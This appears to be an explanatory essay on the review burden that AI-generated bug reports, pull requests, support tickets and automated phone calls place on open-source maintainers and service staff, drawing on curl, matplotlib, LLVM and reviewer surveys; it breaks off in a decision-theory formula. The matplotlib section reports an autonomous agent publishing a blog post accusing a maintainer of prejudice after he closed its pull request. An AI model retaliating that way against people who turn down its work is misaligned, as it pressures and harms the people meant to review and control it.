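# What AI-generated submissions cost open-source maintainers and service staff

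## What agent-generated submissions are and who handles them

An agent-generated submission is a bug report, proposed code change, customer support request or phone call that an AI system produces wholly or mostly and that a person then has to deal with. An agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task, for example by editing files, filling in a web form or placing a call. The sender is the person or organisation whose purpose the submission serves. The recipient is whoever must read, check or answer it. The review cost is the time and attention this takes, whatever the outcome.

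The two most important groups of recipients are maintainers and service staff. Maintainers, who are often unpaid, decide what goes into an open-source project, which is software whose code anyone may read, reuse and offer to improve. Service staff answer an organisation's customers. Some work in contact centres, the departments or outside firms that take calls, emails and chats in bulk, and others answer the phone in a restaurant.

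Maintainers use "slop" to mean low-quality AI-generated material that nobody checked properly before sending. Plenty of agent-generated submissions are not slop, but even correct and useful ones take somebody's time.

### A security report

curl is a tool and code library for transferring data over networks, and its developers put the number of installations at around thirty billion. People who suspect a security flaw in it can report it through HackerOne, a platform that carries such reports privately between outside researchers and software projects. For some years curl also ran a bug bounty, a standing offer of money for confirmed flaws.

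On the morning of 28 December 2023, a user reported a buffer overflow in curl's WebSocket code. A buffer overflow is a flaw in which a program writes past the end of the memory reserved for it. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder, writes in his blog post *The I in LLM stands for intelligence* that the report was in proper English, with details and a proposed fix. He sent the standard acknowledgement and read the code three times without finding the problem. Nineteen minutes after the acknowledgement, he asked where exactly the overflow was. The answers described things that did not exist. He asked again, and that afternoon he closed the report as "not applicable". Stenberg suspects that a language model wrote the replies but says he does not know. The report is now on his public list, *AI slop security reports submitted to curl*.

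That was a light case, handled by one person. Stenberg later estimated on his blog, daniel.haxx.se, that a report usually involves three or four members of the security team, perhaps for 30 minutes each and sometimes for "an hour or three". That comes to between an hour and a half and twelve hours of work per report.

A report of a real flaw takes longer to handle. *The pressure* (2026), by Stenberg, lists the tasks: verify the claim, judge its importance, write a patch, work out when the bug entered the code, write a public advisory, and keep the reporter and the rest of the team informed. curl's current policy, which no longer offers any reward, also requires a number in the CVE system, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. If the flaw affects more than Windows, the team must also warn the people who package curl for operating systems, no more than seven days before the release.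 Since 26 October 2026 the project has asked reporters to file less severe flaws in public, where more people can help. Stenberg does not expect this to reduce the work per report.

Triage is the first step, in which someone decides whether a report is valid, invalid, a duplicate or urgent. Some bounty platforms sell it as a service. According to Intigriti's *Submission lifecycle*, the platform's triage team tries to reproduce the flaw, checks that it falls within the program's scope, and either forwards the report or closes it for a reason such as duplication or spam. Ordinary bug reports need a similar check. Under Ubuntu's *Bug status* rules, for example, a bug in most of the operating system's packages counts as confirmed only when someone other than the original reporter confirms it.

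### A pull request

A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code. A maintainer must review it before merging it into the project. To do so, the maintainer reads the change, works out its intent, weighs the risks, asks for clarification, looks at the tests and decides whether the project can safely accept it.

In February 2026 a GitHub account named crabby-rathbun opened pull request 31132 on matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Willison (2026) records that it answered an issue (a public note of something to fix) that described a possible minor speed gain and was labelled "Good first issue", a label for tasks that suit newcomers. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, had to notice the request, work out who or what had sent it, check it against the project's rules and close it. Matplotlib requires a human who can show an understanding of any new code. PC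 Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request* reports that the request was closed because the issue was open to human contributors only.

In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh describes closing the agent's submission as routine. The agent then published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and insecurity, and he spent more time reading it, replying and writing his own account. If he had accepted the change for review, he would have had to review the code, and the project would have had to maintain it afterwards.

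*An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) covers 1,786 pull requests that maintainers of popular projects had marked as slop. These pull requests typically closed within three days, mostly with no reason given.

### A support ticket

A ticket is the record that help-desk software opens when a customer writes in. For example, a customer whose parcel has not arrived might tell an AI agent to get her money back. The agent finds the shop's contact form, writes a complaint and submits it, and the software opens a numbered ticket and puts it in a queue.

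A service worker then opens the ticket and works out what the customer wants. (Contact centres often call these workers "agents" too.) The worker looks up the order, asks the carrier where the parcel is, and checks that the message was sent on behalf of the account holder. The worker then decides the case under the shop's refund rules, writes a reply, perhaps exchanges further messages, and closes the ticket. If the AI agent sends a second complaint because an hour has passed without an answer, the worker also has to spot the duplicate and merge the two.

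### An automated phone call

Google calls businesses on behalf of people who use Search and Maps. If a customer wants to know how long the wait for a table is, Google's system calls the restaurant. An employee stops what they are doing, listens to the question, checks the tables and gives an estimate, which the system passes to the customer. A booking takes a little more work, since the employee must also agree on a time and party size and write them down. To answer a question about price or stock, someone may have to go and look.

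The service is free for both sides, and Google says it limits repeat calls for the same information and avoids calling late at night or early in the morning. Staff can opt out by telling the caller or by changing a setting in the business's profile. An employee answering a call cannot know whether it will bring in any customers.

### Three degrees of automation

The people behind these submissions did very different amounts of the work.

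In the simplest arrangement, a person pastes AI output into a form, whether or not they have checked it. In autumn 2023, a user told the curl team that code changes for a serious, unannounced flaw had leaked onto the internet. The user credited the finding to Bard, then Google's chatbot. The report mixed details of older flaws into a new and false story, and the team closed it quickly.

A person can also give an agent a task and leave the software to carry it out. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex that write the change, create a separate branch of the code for it and prepare the pull request, with more or less human involvement. In Google's calls, the customer likewise chooses the question and the system does the talking. The refund request in the invented ticket works the same way.

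Other agents act alone. The account on matplotlib belonged to an agent running on OpenClaw, free software for running agents on your own computer. Shambaugh describes owners who give such an agent a personality, start it and come back a week later to see what it has done. He did not yet know who ran this one, but he inferred that it was "more than likely" that no human had told it to attack him. He later published a follow-up titled *The Operator Came Forward*. Even an agent that acts alone has someone who started it, though that person may never see its individual submissions.

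Recipients can seldom tell these cases apart. Rahman and colleagues note that reviewers rarely know how each line of a change came about, so they go by visible signs such as the description, the tests and how the contributor answers questions. In the collection Raskin and colleagues studied, authors disclosed AI use in 14% of cases. Polished machine-written English is weak evidence either way, because reporters who are not fluent in English use the same tools to describe real flaws.

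### When a submission is worth sending

A sender can do well out of submissions that mostly fail. Let p be the chance that the recipient accepts the submission, b_s the sender's benefit if that happens, and c_s the sender's cost of producing it. The benefit may be a bounty, a refund, public credit or the satisfaction of having helped. A sender who counts only their own side submits when

p × b_s > c_s

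The recipient has a benefit too, b_r, for instance a repaired flaw or a new customer, and a review cost, c_r, which falls due whether or not the submission is any good. Counting both sides, the submission is worth sending only when

p × (b_s + b_r) > c_s + c_r

An invented example shows how much the two rules can differ. In it, b_s = 600, b_r = 500, c_s = 2 and c_r = 60, all in minutes. A benefit of 600 means the person would gladly work 600 minutes for it.

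| | p = 0.05 | p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Sender's expected benefit | 30 | 300 |
| Sender's cost | 2 | 2 |
| Both sides' expected benefit | 55 | 550 |
| Both sides' cost | 62 | 62 |

At a one-in-twenty chance, the sender gains by submitting (30 > 2), but the sender and recipient together lose (55 < 62). At an even chance, submitting produces a clear gain both for the sender and for the two combined.

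A submission passes the sender's own test when p exceeds 2/600, or one in three hundred, but it passes the joint test only when p exceeds 62/1,100, about 5.6%. Between those values, a submission benefits the sender on average but loses time overall. The recipient benefits only when p exceeds 60/500, or 12%, so a submission at 10% passes the joint test even though, on average, it takes ten more minutes of the recipient's time than it gives back. Recipients who never agreed to this arrangement may object that the joint test ignores whose minutes are gained or lost.

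These numbers can be compared with curl's. When Stenberg wrote up the WebSocket case, the project had received 415 reports under its bounty and confirmed 64 (15%) as security problems. That rate is an average over careful and careless reporters. The assumed review time of 60 minutes is shorter than Stenberg's estimate for curl, which starts at 90 minutes.

The rules also treat c_r as fixed, although a confirmed flaw leads to many further tasks and a more convincing false report takes longer to dismiss. They leave out the benefit to the software's users when a flaw is fixed, and the bugs that go unrepaired because security reports take precedence over nearly everything else.

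### Effort as a screen

For a long time, c_s was more than two minutes. Suppose a plausible report takes three hours to write and everything else in the example stays the same. The sender's test then requires p above 180/600, or 30%, so nobody sends the one-in-twenty report. Senders hold it back because of the time they would spend writing it, without considering the recipient's time.

GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* describes what contributing involved when projects took contributions by mailing list. A contributor had to subscribe, learn the project's customs, format the change correctly and explain why it mattered. This did not guarantee quality, but it selected for people who had engaged with the project. The programmer Mitchell Hashimoto writes that in his own twenty years of projects, the effort "naturally filtered out" many low-quality contributions. He is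 quoted on the Plone project's forum under the title *Vouch GitHub Action to handle AI slop and low-quality comments and PRs*. Now a tool can generate a pull request in seconds, but reviewing it takes about as long as before.

The old screen was crude and kept out some reports worth sending. With c_s at 180, the joint test passes above 240/1,100, about 22%, so a report with a 25% chance would have been worth sending, but its author didn't send it. GitHub concedes that the barrier shut people out, and many projects worked for years to lower it. The pull request and the "Good first issue" label were part of that work. Bounties encouraged submissions by raising b_s instead. Stenberg says that the money always drew "luck seekers" who searched the code for suspicious patterns and reported whatever turned up.

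Those reports did little harm while they lasted, because they were obviously careless and the team could discard them at a glance. A detailed, well-argued report used to mean that somebody had probably spent hours on the problem, which gave a maintainer a reason to spend an hour on it in return. A language model can produce the same detail and argument even if nobody has looked at the code, and the maintainer has to read the whole report to find out whether anyone has.

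## The view that reviewers' attention is a shared resource being overused

When a maintainer spends an hour on a report and finds nothing in it, everyone else who needs that maintainer waits an hour longer. Baltes, Cheong and Treude (2026) base their account of AI-generated submissions in *AI Slop and the Software Commons* on this loss to others, describing reviewers' time and expertise as a finite shared resource. AI tools let contributors produce more changes than reviewers have time to check, so software projects face what they call a tragedy of the commons.

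In his 1968 essay "The Tragedy of the Commons", the ecologist Garrett Hardin imagined herders who share a pasture. A herder who adds an animal keeps all the profit from it, while all the herders share the loss of grass. Each therefore keeps adding animals until the pasture fails for everybody. Baltes and colleagues compare contributors to the herders and reviewers' time to the grass.

The idea is older than generative AI. Nadia Eghbal's *Working in Public* (2020) applies it to open-source maintainers. Any number of users can copy a program without using it up, but they can use up its maintainers' attention. *Making is Show Business now* (Danco, 2020) quotes her complaint about "excessive participation from users vying for a maintainer's attention" and calls the situation an upside-down tragedy of the commons.

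LLVM, a widely used collection of compiler tools, has since adopted Eghbal's term "extractive" in its rules on AI. A contribution is extractive if reviewing and merging it takes more effort than it is worth to the people who run the project. LLVM's rule compares a submission's value with the time needed to review it, while the commons argument also includes the delay to everyone else in the queue.

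### How the queue grows

A hypothetical team has 20 hours a week for reviewing and receives 15 good submissions a week that take an hour each, so it has five hours to spare. Then AI tools bring in 40 more submissions a week that take 30 minutes each. The load rises to 35 hours a week, and the backlog grows by 15 hours every week. After four weeks the queue holds 60 hours of work, and a submission that arrives then waits three weeks. If the team works in order of arrival, it gets through fewer than nine good submissions a week instead of 15.

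The first ten extra submissions fit into the five spare hours. The eleventh makes someone wait, although its sender did the same thing as the first ten senders.

Suppose that 55 different people sent that week's submissions and that all of them will need the team again. One more half-hour submission takes about 33 seconds of reviewing time from each of them, if spread evenly. Its sender may get a bug fixed or an entry on a public record, and loses the same 33 seconds as everyone else. If one sender held back, it would hardly help, because the others would still send theirs.

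A real team would not let the backlog grow forever, and might read faster instead. To fit 35 hours of work into 20, it would have to give the one-hour submissions 34 minutes and the half-hour ones 17. Baltes and colleagues expect reviewers under this pressure to miss defects, because generated code tends to look correct. Part of the work then falls to whoever has to trace the fault months later.

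Senders also can't see how much work reviewers already have. A project's public page shows how many pull requests are open, but not how many hours they will take or how many hours the reviewers have. Private channels don't show even the number of reports. GamingOnLinux's *Linux head says AI tools are great* (2026) reprints a 17 May message in which Linus Torvalds, who leads development of the Linux kernel, wrote that AI reports had made the kernel's security list "almost entirely unmanageable". According to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports*, researchers were running the same tools on the same code and sending the results to a private list. The same bugs often arrive from several researchers on one day, according to the kernel's new documentation, quoted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*. Even if every report is correct, somebody has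 to read each duplicate to find out that it adds little or nothing.

### What developers report

In *An Endless Stream of AI Slop*, Baltes, Cheong and Treude (2026) studied how developers talk about the problem. In September 2025 they searched three programming forums on Reddit and the discussion site Hacker News for the exact phrase "ai slop". They collected 1,154 posts and labelled them by theme with the help of an AI tool. One of the researchers then checked every label and changed 234.

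One team in the posts received 30 pull requests a day for six reviewers, or five each. A reviewer described feeling like "the first human being to ever lay eyes on this code". Another saw no benefit in faster development if the team then had to spend longer on review. Several complaints concern companies where managers had told staff to use AI tools. Baltes and colleagues argue that such orders raise the number of pull requests without raising the number of reviewers, so the problem can arise even when reviewers are paid.

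The study describes the complaint but doesn't measure how common it is. People who write "AI slop" have usually made up their minds about it, and the researchers excluded one thread because it dealt with successful uses of AI. They say their counts do not represent developers in general. The search also can't distinguish a shortage of attention from a surplus of bad work, because every discussion in it was about bad work.

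### Competent submissions in large numbers

If the problem is a shortage of reviewers' attention, their workload should rise with the number of submissions even when every submission is competent. In the example, the 40 extra submissions take 20 hours to review whether they are sound or nonsense. People who blame careless senders would expect the workload to ease once senders check their work. The two views are therefore best compared in a project that receives many good submissions.

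GitHub takes this view in its "Eternal September" post. The name refers to Usenet, an early network of discussion groups, where a wave of new university students arrived each September and the regulars taught them the customs. From 1993, commercial internet providers brought in newcomers all year round. Even if these newcomers were no worse than the students, they could overwhelm the regulars because there were too many to teach. GitHub says that most contributors today act in good faith, and that even well-meant submissions can overwhelm maintainers when there are more than they can handle. It offers no measurements for this, and because it hosts projects and sells AI coding tools, it has reasons to prefer an explanation that blames nobody. It also calls the coming growth in contributions "a good thing".

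Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* describes the strain that mostly valid reports put on maintainers. The curl team had asked to join OSS-Scanner, a service with which the AI company Anthropic scans open-source code for security flaws. On 5 November 2026, an automated email delivered 45 reports at once, each with a way to reproduce the problem and many with a suggested fix. Of the 45, 41 identified real problems. The maintainers worked "fiercely" for days to reach a first verdict on each report, and eleven of the bugs were still unfixed when Stenberg wrote. He said the project might reconsider taking part.

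The reports in the batch were too long, and they presented all 45 findings as vulnerabilities when the team accepted only five. Better judgement by the sender would have saved some of the work, but 41 real faults would still have needed repair. Confirmed vulnerabilities are also no longer rare. Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, announced twenty-two for a single release in October.

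Stenberg refuses to call such reports slop, because they are accurate. Baltes and colleagues disagree in part. They count the padding as slop, since it takes time to read and doesn't help anyone judge the finding. This definition weakens their own argument, because if anything that wastes a reviewer's time is slop, then "slop overloads reviewers" is true by definition. The claim worth testing is that short, correct submissions also overload reviewers once there are enough of them. Measurements of pull requests do not settle this yet. A study of 294 repositories by Afroz and colleagues, summarised by Raskin and colleagues, found more pull requests and a lower merge rate in 2025, which one would expect under either view.

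### Whether maintainers can ignore submissions

One objection to comparing reviewers' attention to a shared pasture is that maintainers can decline to read a report. Most open-source projects promise their users nothing, so by this reasoning the overload is partly a choice.

The curl team accepted no vulnerability reports throughout July 2026 and told visitors to its HackerOne page to come back in August. Stenberg describes the result as "fine". The maintainers felt relief within days and returned to code and pull requests they had neglected. The rules for organisations that issue their own CVE numbers require an answer within 72 hours for some critical flaws, but no such flaw came up, and no paying customer suffered.

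This is good evidence that a project can stop accepting reports for a month, but weaker evidence that it can stop for good. Stenberg wrote on the day the pause ended, when he did not know whether attackers had taken advantage of it. He expected held-back reports to arrive together, with more duplicates than usual. In mid-September a researcher at Anthropic reported the most serious of the twenty-two October vulnerabilities, which under rare conditions allowed a malicious server to run its own code on a curl user's machine. The team confirmed the flaw within hours and brought the release forward by two weeks. Stenberg thinks a successful attack is unlikely, but the team could judge that only because it had read the report.

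Curl cannot simply ignore minor flaws either. The team discussed dismissing all low-severity ones, but found that the CVE system has an appeals process, so if curl refuses a number to a real vulnerability, somebody else will issue one. Some maintainers also sell support for curl, which obliges them to deliver secure releases. When people tell Stenberg to ignore anything AI had a part in, he answers that this "cannot be done and it doesn't help", because the flaws are real whoever found them.

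To ignore only the bad submissions, a team must first identify them. The team in the example has five spare hours and 55 submissions. If sorting comes on top of review, it can spend about five and a half minutes sorting each submission before good ones are delayed, even if it then rejects all 40 extra submissions without a full review. Deciding often takes longer than that. One of the 45 findings sent to curl had the problem backwards, and its recommended patch would have created the vulnerability it warned about. The email's severity grades didn't help either, since the only finding marked medium turned out to be low.

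The objection is stronger for pull requests. If nobody reviews a proposed feature, users still have the software they had before. Pull requests and ordinary bug reports piled up at curl during July, but the team later brought them back to their usual number. With pull requests, the loss falls mainly on contributors with good work to offer. In an earlier survey cited by Rahman and colleagues, about 30% of people whose pull requests had failed said the experience had discouraged them.

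### Whether attention can grow

One objection to the commons comparison is that a project, unlike a pasture, can add reviewers. In the example, one more person working 15 hours a week would stop the backlog from growing. The objection is partly right, but someone has to pay for the extra reviewers. On daniel.haxx.se in May 2026, Stenberg asked the companies that use curl to fund more developers and added that he expected nothing significant to change. The July pause gave companies another reason to pay, because support continued for customers under contract, but no new customers signed up. Stenberg concludes that commercial users were not worried. Each may also have hoped that somebody else would pay, which would be a second commons problem.

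Money also can't produce an experienced reviewer at short notice. LLVM's maintainers used to review almost any change, because someone who posted one might become a long-term contributor. The project trains its next maintainers by reviewing beginners' work. If submitting a change no longer suggests that someone might stay, reviewers have less reason to spend time on strangers, and fewer strangers become reviewers. Unlike a pasture, which recovers when herders leave it alone, review capacity grows only when reviewers spend some of it on beginners who can't yet contribute much.

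Tools might also reduce the load. Baltes and colleagues reply that as long as a human has to check any part of each contribution, total review time grows with the number of contributions. That is correct, but it does not show that tools will fail. If a tool halved the time for every review in the example, the load would fall from 35 hours to 17.5, and the backlog would start to shrink. The team would have two and a half hours to spare each week, enough for ten more AI-generated submissions at 15 minutes each. Tools will reduce the load if they cut the time per submission faster than the number of submissions grows, and the commons argument does not determine either rate.

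The demand on reviewers' attention depends partly on how much human checking a project is willing to give up. In *AI is destroying Open Source, and it's not even good yet* (2026), Geerling, who manages more than 300 projects, would accept unreviewed AI code in a personal weather display but not in software that could cause harm if it broke. Baltes and colleagues point out that reviewers have to verify an AI reviewer's comments, and that such a tool may repeat the mistakes of the one that wrote the code. But they would let a tool act alone, for example by closing duplicate reports, once a project has measured the tool's error rate and found it acceptable. No human checks those submissions, so they no longer draw on reviewers' attention.

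### Rules for a shared resource

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied real communities that, unlike Hardin's herders, kept pastures, fisheries and similar resources going for a long time by making and enforcing their own rules. Baltes and colleagues turn her eight principles for managing shared resources into proposals for software projects. Contributors would state which AI tools they used, which parts they checked by hand and how they tested the result. Reviewers would send back incomplete work, and maintainers would limit the open pull requests of people who keep breaking the rules. When reviewers are short of time, projects would require tests and a detailed explanation for every code change, not only for risky ones. The researchers ask projects that adopt these proposals to measure review effort before and after.

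Ostrom's cases suit a company team, where the same people send and review changes, so a colleague who floods the queue will be waiting in it next week. Many open-source senders are strangers. The 1,786 slop pull requests that Raskin and colleagues collected came from 1,074 accounts, and the median account had opened one. Even if every project had banned each account after its first slop pull request to any of them, the bans would have stopped at most 712 of the 1,786. Someone who never comes back doesn't lose the 33 seconds in the example and has no reason to fear losing access. The harm such people do falls on others, as with a factory's smoke, so the shared pasture is a poor comparison. Baltes and colleagues allow for this by also addressing the companies that build coding agents, the employers who reward pull-request counts and the teachers of new programmers, all of whom can influence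 senders before they reach any project.

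## The view that careless senders are the cause

The comparison with a shared pasture treats all senders alike, but a rival view distinguishes between them. In a keynote early in 2026 at FOSDEM, an open-source conference in Brussels, Stenberg described the false reports that had worn out the curl team, then said that the real problem was people and not AI. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026), published by the news site LWN, reports his reasoning that someone who asks a language model for a security flaw and forwards the answer unchecked gets "really stupid things", while a clever person with a good tool "can do really good stuff". Stenberg himself had used AI tools to find more than 100 bugs in curl that code analysers, security audits and other methods had missed, though a person still had to decide which findings were real and which mattered.

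On this view, the burden on maintainers and service staff comes from people who send work that nobody has checked or will answer for. Who or what wrote the work matters much less. Some projects act on this belief. *You can contribute if you* (Robles and German, 2026) reports that Ghostty, a terminal program, and Polars, a data library, restrict outsiders' use of AI but let maintainers use it as they see fit. The exemption for maintainers would make little sense if generated code were itself the problem.

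LLVM's *[docs] Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions*, the note that accompanied LLVM's rule on AI, points out that open-source projects have always received nuisance contributions. But LLVM had managed without a formal ban until 2025, when the number of such contributions made with language models grew. Careless senders also can't explain that growth on their own, because they were there before it. Stenberg concedes this when he says that AI "makes it easy to submit reports". The view is more convincing as a claim that, whatever caused the growth, the work would become manageable again if senders checked each submission and answered for it afterwards.

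### Rules that make a person answerable

Under LLVM's rule, contributors may use any tool, but they must read and review everything it generates before asking anyone else to. The contributor counts as the author, is fully accountable, and should be able to answer questions during review. The proposal behind the rule, *[RFC] LLVM AI tool policy*, was meant to let contributors use AI, which most people at a round table of LLVM developers wanted to do, and to give maintainers grounds for refusing unwanted work.

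CloudNativePG, a database project, tells contributors that "The AI generated it" is "never an acceptable answer". *To Ban or not to Ban?* (2026) quotes this rule and explains that accountability means answering for the work during review and maintaining it later, not taking the blame. Mastodon, the social network software, uses the same words as CloudNativePG to hold the human contributor solely responsible, and LLVM took some of its policy text from Fedora. The projects' agreement is therefore less independent than a list of their rules would suggest.

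The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* divides the work between the person and the tool. An AI assistant that finds a significant bug must try to reproduce it, stop if the bug is not real, write and test a fix, and state what it could not verify. It must never send anything itself. A person reviews the result and adds the "Signed-off-by" line, which legally certifies the right to submit the code.

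NumPy, SciPy and Matplotlib accept code written with AI if the contributor discloses it, but they don't accept bug descriptions written by AI. Robles and German explain that tests can often separate good code from bad, while a report of an imaginary bug looks like a real one until somebody tries to reproduce it. So the sender's check is the only one a bug report gets before it reaches a maintainer.

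### What 239 reviewers reported

Rahman and colleagues surveyed reviewers online for two months and received 261 responses. They kept 239 after dropping one from a person who had not consented and 21 with more than half the answers missing. The respondents came from 31 countries, with 64% from the United States, Canada, Bangladesh, Germany and India. The researchers recruited through LinkedIn and public email addresses, 516 from projects known to receive agents' pull requests and 3,357 from other mature projects. Of the respondents, 78% had reviewed at least ten pull requests in which they believed AI had produced most of the change, and 49% had reviewed more than forty.

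The questionnaire combined rating scales and tick-lists with open questions. It covered how review had changed, what a pull request needs before it gets a detailed review, what makes reviewers postpone one, how they treat newcomers, and what they consider fair.

Since AI-authored pull requests became common in their projects, 78% of respondents had seen more pull requests that needed review, and 58% called the increase moderate or significant. Low-effort AI submissions from newcomers were a problem for 61%, but a major one for only 26%.

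Most respondents did not reject AI-authored work outright. Before a detailed review, 67% wanted the automated tests to pass, 57% wanted a clear description or statement of intent, and 42% wanted evidence that a known person would maintain the code. Respondents postponed pull requests with vague, generic descriptions (65%), very large ones that had not been split up (51%), and ones that changed the program's behaviour without tests (51%). Only 13% left AI-authored pull requests until last, and only 19% applied the same criteria regardless of author.

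The open answers are consistent with this. One respondent objected to work that "saves the author ten minutes and costs the reviewer an hour". In 61% of the 128 usable answers on unequal effort, respondents said AI use was acceptable when the sender visibly understood the change and took responsibility for it. Many said that when they saw little human work behind a submission, they checked whether it was safe to merge but no longer tried to teach anyone.

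The answers to one set of questions give this view less support. Respondents rated how likely they would be to accept eight kinds of change that had passed the project's automated tests, without asking for more explanation, first from a human author and then from an AI. The table gives the share who answered "likely" or "very likely".

| Kind of change | Human author | AI author |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86.2% | 73.6% |
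| Documentation | 85.4% | 66.9% |
| Added tests | 79.5% | 61.5% |
| Restructuring meant to leave behaviour unchanged | 52.3% | 19.7% |
| Performance | 23.0% | 12.1% |
| Code that runs several tasks at once | 12.1% | 11.3% |
| Complex new feature | 11.7% | 7.5% |
| Security-sensitive code | 8.4% | 5.4% |

If authorship made no difference, the two columns would match. But respondents weren't told whether anyone had checked the AI's change, and a reviewer who reads "AI-generated" may assume that nobody did. The large gap for restructured code fits this explanation, since tests often can't show that behaviour is unchanged and the reviewer has to rely on the author's care. The survey can't distinguish distrust of AI from distrust of unchecked work. An experiment could do so by showing reviewers the same change under a human's name and an AI's, each with and without evidence of checking.

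The gaps are probably too large as well. The human version always came first, and the wording of the AI version put more emphasis on human explanation, so Rahman and colleagues treat the differences as upper bounds. Respondents described their own habits and likely reactions to hypothetical cases, and nobody compared these answers with their actual reviews. Some questions mentioned low-effort submissions, which may have encouraged the worry they were measuring. People with strong opinions may also have been more willing to take part. The percentages reflect what these reviewers consider good reasons to refuse or delay a submission, but not how much of their time each problem takes.

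### Correct changes that are hard to review

The survey distinguishes a submission's correctness from its reviewability, which is the extent to which it gives the recipient the context, evidence and accountable person needed to judge it efficiently. Two hypothetical pull requests to a program that reads dates from spreadsheets show the difference.

In one submission, an agent fixes a crash on empty files, but it also renames functions and moves code around in 60 files. All of the changes are correct. The submission is described as bringing "improved robustness". No test reproduces the crash, and the sender doesn't answer questions. The reviewer spends four hours checking the changes and finds no errors.

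The other submission changes twelve lines so that the program accepts dates written with full stops. Its description links to the bug report, and it includes a test that failed before the change and passes now. The contributor admits that two-digit years still don't work, because it isn't clear which century to assume. The reviewer understands the submission in ten minutes, answers the question about the century and sends the change back to be finished.

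Rahman and colleagues call the extra work in the crash fix "reviewability debt", meaning the burden on reviewers when a pull request looks complete but leaves its purpose, scope, testing or ownership unsettled. Reviewers bear it immediately, through defensive checks and repeated questions, while other contributors wait longer for review and get less teaching. The researchers drew the idea from patterns in the answers and did not measure it in hours. It widens the meaning of carelessness to include senders who take great care over the code but give little thought to the reviewer.

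### What should happen if senders check their work

The careless-sender view predicts that maintainers and service staff would have less work if senders checked their submissions, even if senders used AI as much as before. The invented figures from the earlier sections illustrate two ways this could happen.

First, fewer bad submissions would be worth sending. The sender in that example spent two minutes and gained on average if the chance of acceptance was above one in 300. If the sender had to spend an hour reading and testing, the chance would need to be above 60/600, or 10%. Sender and recipient together would gain if it was above 120/1,100, or about 11%, so an hour of honest checking would nearly align the sender's interest with their joint interest. A sender who discovered during that hour that the bug didn't exist would have no reason to submit.

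Second, the remaining submissions would take less time to review. The team in the other example had five spare hours a week and 40 extra submissions of 30 minutes each. If better evidence halved the time for each, the team could handle 20 of them, and the backlog would stop growing only if checking also led senders to drop the other 20. If the tools were good enough that 30 of the 40 passed the senders' checks, the team would still fall behind by two and a half hours a week, even though no sender had been careless. On this view, better checking by senders should help most where most submissions are bad, and much less in a case like the batch of 45 reports to curl, most of which were right.

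Recipients also need to know which submitters have checked their work. Stenberg required reporters to declare their use of AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting to it. In the survey, 82% of respondents gave a lot of weight to a newcomer's professional response to feedback and 81% to good evidence of testing, but only 23% to an active GitHub profile. Rahman and colleagues argue that responding well to feedback is hard without understanding the change. That is probably true of someone who pastes in a chatbot's answers, but it is less certain when a capable agent responds. As Robles and German point out, AI can now produce the description, the tests, the replies to review comments and the revised code.

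### Submissions with no person behind them

The rules described so far assume that a person reads the submission before it goes out. When an agent acts alone, there may be no such person, and Robles and German call accountability in these cases "unassignable". They think a project should either require a human operator to accept responsibility or reject such submissions. LLVM bans agents that act in its online spaces without human approval. The maintainers of Vitest, a testing tool, label fully automated submissions "maybe automated" and close them after three days unless a real person responds, according to Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*.

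Here too, the person who started the agent and stopped watching it was arguably careless. In the matplotlib case, the operator eventually came forward. That may settle whom to blame, but it doesn't help a reviewer who needs to know now why the code works as it does. Telling people to check their submissions doesn't help either if they don't know the submissions exist.

A human sender checks the work beforehand and answers for it afterwards. An agent might manage the checking alone. It could reproduce a bug, test a fix and list what it had not verified, as the kernel's instructions require, and its report might be easier to judge than many from people. Answering for the work is harder, because somebody has to repair the code if it fails a year later. LLVM has made one exception to its ban, for a bot that uses language models to maintain some of the project's build files. LLVM's council approved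 the bot, so in effect the project answers for it, but maintainers have no such arrangement with agents they never invited.

### Honest newcomers

A demand for proof of care is hardest on people nobody in the project knows. In the survey, 81% of respondents would give special treatment to a newcomer's pull request that looked like a careless, one-off AI submission. Most often they would ask the newcomer to demonstrate understanding before review (56%) or to discuss the issue before submitting (38%). A third would hold newcomers to a higher standard than established contributors, but only 13% would close a pull request because it looked like unmodified AI output.

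Rahman and colleagues think stricter entry rules can be fair if the project explains what is missing and lets the contributor try again. This standard is reasonable, but the researchers asked reviewers about it, not the newcomers it affects. Some projects are also harsher than the respondents said they would be. The maintainers of Mypy, a Python tool, close new contributors' pull requests if AI wrote most of the code with little human input. PocketBase, a server program, temporarily closed pull requests to everyone except existing collaborators because of AI spam. Hora and colleagues say it is unclear whether such restrictions are sustainable, and call for research on whether they discourage legitimate contributors. Afroz and colleagues, whose study Rahman and colleagues summarise, estimate that the merge rate for one-time contributors fell about 18% below its expected level. Worse submissions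 could explain the drop, as could reviewers becoming less patient with strangers.

Language is another difficulty. Robles and German argue that a policy should not shut out people who can take part only with AI's help, whether they lack technical knowledge or English. Directus, a data management tool, lets contributors use AI to draft or translate their messages. DuckDB, a database, wants people to write their own comments, and its maintainers may hide any they believe AI wrote. A contributor who understands a change but writes poor English could easily explain it to Directus but might have trouble at DuckDB.

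Some projects want newcomers to do the work themselves, however well they have checked the AI's version. At LLVM, a newcomer's well-tested, well-explained change written with AI could get a full review for an ordinary issue, but the project forbids AI tools on issues labelled "good first issue" because it keeps these tasks for learning. Zig, a programming language, bans AI-generated contributions altogether. Its developers say that reviewing work done with AI "does nothing to help them add new, confident, trustworthy contributors".

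## Why an agent can foresee the effect and still leave out the recipient's cost

An agent acting alone has to consider the reviewer's time in its own decision, because nobody else may do so before the submission goes out. It can leave that time out either by failing to predict that a maintainer will spend an hour on the submission, or by predicting the hour correctly and giving it no weight.

### Prediction and valuation

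Decision theory writes a choice as the action with the highest expected value:

a* = argmax_a Σ_o P(o | a) × V(o)

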